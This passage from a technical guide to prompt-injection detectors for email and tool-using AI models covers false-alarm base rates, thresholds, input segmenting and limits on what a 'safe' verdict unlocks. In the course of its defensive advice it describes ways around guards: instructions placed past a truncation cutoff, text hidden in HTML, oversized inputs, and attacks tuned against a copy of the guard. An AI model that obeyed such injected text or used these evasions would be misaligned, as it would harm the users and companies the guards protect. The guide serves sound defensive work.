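A narrow guard can therefore beat a much larger general model when its training data resembles its job, but it may lose that advantage on other kinds of text. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven guards on legal contracts with injected instructions and judged none of them usable. Some flagged nearly every contract, and others flagged almost none. The Horizon Labs guard was best at scoring an altered contract above its original, but it seemed to detect editing in general rather than hostile edits.

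A detector's false positive rate is easier to predict than its detection rate. Liu's fifteen detectors ranked similarly by false positive rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench (a rank correlation of 0.67), and much less similarly by detection rate (0.28). But false positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool results. Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of τ-bench's tool results.

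### How many alarms are real

Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate looks low, because malicious texts are rare. Suppose the company's assistant receives 100,000 tool results, of which 100 are malicious. The guard detects 64% of the malicious results and flags 5% of the harmless ones, roughly Prompt Guard 2's rates on injected tool results in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

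The guard catches 64 of the malicious results and misses 36. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 4,995 false alarms. Of its 5,059 alarms, only 64 are real, or about 1.3%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of texts that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

Better detection hardly changes this. If the guard caught all 100 malicious results, 2.0% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would leave about 100 false alarms, and 39% of alarms would be real. If a person needs a minute to review each alarm, the lower rate would cut the review time from 84 hours to less than three.

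Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a guard that cleared everything would be right 99.9% of the time. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in LLMail-Inject, a public set of attacks on an email assistant. In one phase, 0.814% of submissions achieved everything the attacker wanted, and in the other, 0.337% did. A model that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate on either phase.

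Small tests can't establish a false positive rate this low. If a guard raises no false alarms on 100 harmless texts, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its false positive rate is still about 3.7%. At that rate, it would raise about 3,700 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless results. Several of the zero false positive rates in the comparison by Li and colleagues come from tests on 100 texts, so the true rates could be that high.

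To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,840 harmless texts without a single false alarm. The texts should come from many senders and tasks, because twenty copies of one newsletter are closer to one independent result than to twenty. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench, which would put the upper bound on its false-alarm rate near 0.25%. Many of those records share a format, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

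### Choosing the threshold

A company can set the threshold based on how many false alarms its staff can check. If they can check 100 for every 100,000 harmless tool results, the threshold should be at the 99.9th percentile of the guard's scores on harmless results. The company should then measure the false-alarm rate on a separate sample, because the rate looks lower on the results used to choose the threshold. If the guard catches too few attacks at that threshold, the company needs more reviewers or a better guard.

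Biswas's results show how to tell a badly placed threshold from a guard that can't separate attacks from harmless text. In one test, documents contained hidden instructions to change the form of the model's output, for example by translating it. With a threshold chosen on ordinary prompts, the judge built on Qwen2.5 7B missed 80.5% of these attacks. Its AUC was still 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold should catch many more attacks while adding a modest number of false alarms.

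The encoders had a worse problem that moving the threshold can't fix, because they often scored harmless documents higher than attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.63, and Protect AI's detector had 0.42, so it usually gave the harmless document the higher score. When Biswas reset their thresholds on the right kind of document, still aiming for 1% false positives, the two detectors missed 96.0% and 99.3% of the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* found a similar limit for the detectors it trained, in that no threshold gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the harmless public prompts.

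Many companies will also want a person to review scores in a middle range. That review would have caught the reframed requests that Jev cleared, but it helps less when a guard gives a wrong score near 0 or 1. Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector scored 69 to 97% of the instructions hidden in Biswas's documents below 0.03, so a company that reviewed everything between 0.3 and 0.7 would see none of these.

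Biswas points out that the low thresholds partly force this result, because a missed attack must score below the threshold. But the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below even those thresholds. A random check of cleared texts wouldn't find many misses either. In the example with 100,000 tool results, a sample of 1,000 cleared ones has only about a 32% chance of including any of the 36 missed attacks.

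Confidence also means different things in different models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined the verdicts that flipped when general judges saw the same material in a different order. GPT-6's confidence was below 0.9 in all 23 of its flips, while 70% of Qwen3.5's flips happened at 0.9 or above. Sending every verdict below 0.9 to a person would therefore have caught all of GPT-6's flips but only 30% of Qwen3.5's. Jev's probabilities for the same answer also differed by 0.055 on average between a yes-or-no question and a choice between options, so a developer who changes the form of the question should set the threshold again.

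### Restricting what the guard can write

Two of the generative guards Young tested sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers were harmful, including a complete fake news article and a script for manipulating people.

Young suspects that the guards reverted to their earlier training as general assistants, but did not test this. The rates are approximate, because a program identified the answers by their length and conversational style, and Young checked only a sample. The wording of the guard's prompt may also matter. With other prompt templates, 13 to 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no verdict that the program could read.

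A developer can prevent most of the resulting harm because a guard only needs to return a label. The program can read the probabilities of the label tokens without letting the guard write an answer. If those probabilities don't add up to nearly 1, the program should treat the text as not cleared.

If the program has to read written output, it should accept only an exact match with one of the permitted labels and treat anything else as a flag. A program that looks for the word "unsafe" and clears everything else would have counted the fake news article as a "safe" verdict. An attacker who can trigger malformed output can then get harmless mail blocked, but the company loses some email rather than its invoices.

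The guard doesn't need tools or secrets to label an email, so it shouldn't be able to open links, search the mailbox or read the company's passwords. If a verdict depends on whether the sender is a known supplier, an ordinary program can look up the address and combine the result with the guard's score. The guard never holds the supplier list, so nothing written in an email can make it reveal the list.

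The assistant shouldn't see any text the guard writes either, because an attacker may have influenced it. *RAISED* (2026) describes a simple arrangement in which Prompt Guard 2 checks each new tool result. A program then passes on cleared results unchanged and replaces flagged ones with a fixed notice that data was omitted.

Replacing the whole result can remove a lot of useful information. If a tool returns 50 customer reviews together, replacing the result because of one malicious review also removes the other 49, an outcome a competitor might want. Checking each review separately avoids this, but the guard would then miss an instruction spread over several reviews.

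### Giving both models the same text

A verdict only covers the text that the guard read. Prompt Guard 2's 512-token window holds a little under 400 English words, while the assistant may read a whole email thread. If the program truncates the email for the guard but not for the assistant, an attacker can put the request for invoices after the cutoff.

If the program instead splits the email into segments, as recommended in hipocap's copy of Meta's model card, it can use the highest segment score as the score for the whole email. The segments should overlap, because a cut could otherwise split the attack. With segments of W tokens starting every s tokens, any passage of up to W − s tokens appears complete in at least one segment. Sheltron, another detector in Liu's study, uses segments of 1,024 tokens starting every 768, so this holds for any passage of up to 256 tokens.

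Splitting documents into segments raises the false positive rate for long documents. A 10,000-token contract makes 20 segments of up to 512 tokens. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the contract would have an 18% chance of at least one. The company should set the threshold using the highest segment score from each document, and include long documents in the sample.

Other guards can handle long inputs in ways a developer might not expect. Most of the detectors in Liu's study cut the text off at their limit, usually 512 tokens. Prismor's documented setup cuts the entire prompt at 512 tokens, which on a long input removes the part that tells the model to begin its answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a judge with a window of about 32,000 tokens rejected most longer items instead of scoring them. Jev's limit is 64,000 tokens, according to Li and colleagues.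 Rejecting a long text is safer than silently cutting it, but only if the application treats a missing verdict as a flag. Otherwise an attacker can get past the guard by making the email longer.

The two models can also receive different versions of a short text. Chen and colleagues supply each web page in their benchmark as HTML, as Markdown, as the outline that screen readers use, and as a screenshot. The HTML may contain a sentence that is invisible on the screen, and converting the page to Markdown may remove it. A filter that checks only the Markdown may therefore miss text that an assistant reads in the HTML.

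Cleaning up the guard's input to reduce false alarms can create this mismatch. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its detection rate barely changed. Removing markup from software documentation had a similar effect on false alarms. Such changes are the free improvement Liu describes only if the assistant also receives the cleaned version. Otherwise, an attacker can hide instructions in whatever the program removed for the guard.

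The safest order is to prepare the text exactly as the assistant will receive it, run the guard on that version, and pass on the same stored copy. Attachments and linked pages need their own check when the assistant opens them. For a linked page, the program should keep the copy the guard cleared, because the owner can change the live page after the check.

### Permissions after a "safe" verdict

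In the example with 100,000 tool results, the guard clears 94,941, of which 36 are malicious. The share of malicious texts falls from 0.1% before the check to about 0.038% among the cleared texts, a reduction by a factor of only about 2.6. The reduction is smaller still if the attacker has practised on a copy of the guard and sends only texts that pass.

A "safe" verdict should therefore never give a text more authority than it had before. A stranger still wrote the cleared email, so it shouldn't move into the part of the prompt reserved for the developer's instructions, unlock another tool or let the assistant skip an approval. The guard should only be able to take permissions away, for example by blocking an email or making the assistant treat it as read-only.

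The assistant can therefore read the delivery notice and draft a reply, but an employee has to approve sending invoices to a new outside address. This applies whether the guard scored the email 0.01 or 0.40. The approval screen should show the actual address and files, because an assistant that has followed the attacker's instructions may also describe the message misleadingly. The approval rule doesn't depend on recognising an injection, so it can stop an attack that the guard and the assistant both missed.

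Such approvals still reduce successful attacks once a company has a guard. Suppose 5% of the malicious results that reach the assistant would hijack it, and employees catch nine out of ten of the harmful actions that follow. With approvals and no guard, the 100 malicious results lead to 0.5 successful attacks on average. With the guard and no approvals, the 36 that it misses lead to an average of 1.8, assuming they are as likely to work as the rest. With both, the average is 0.18.
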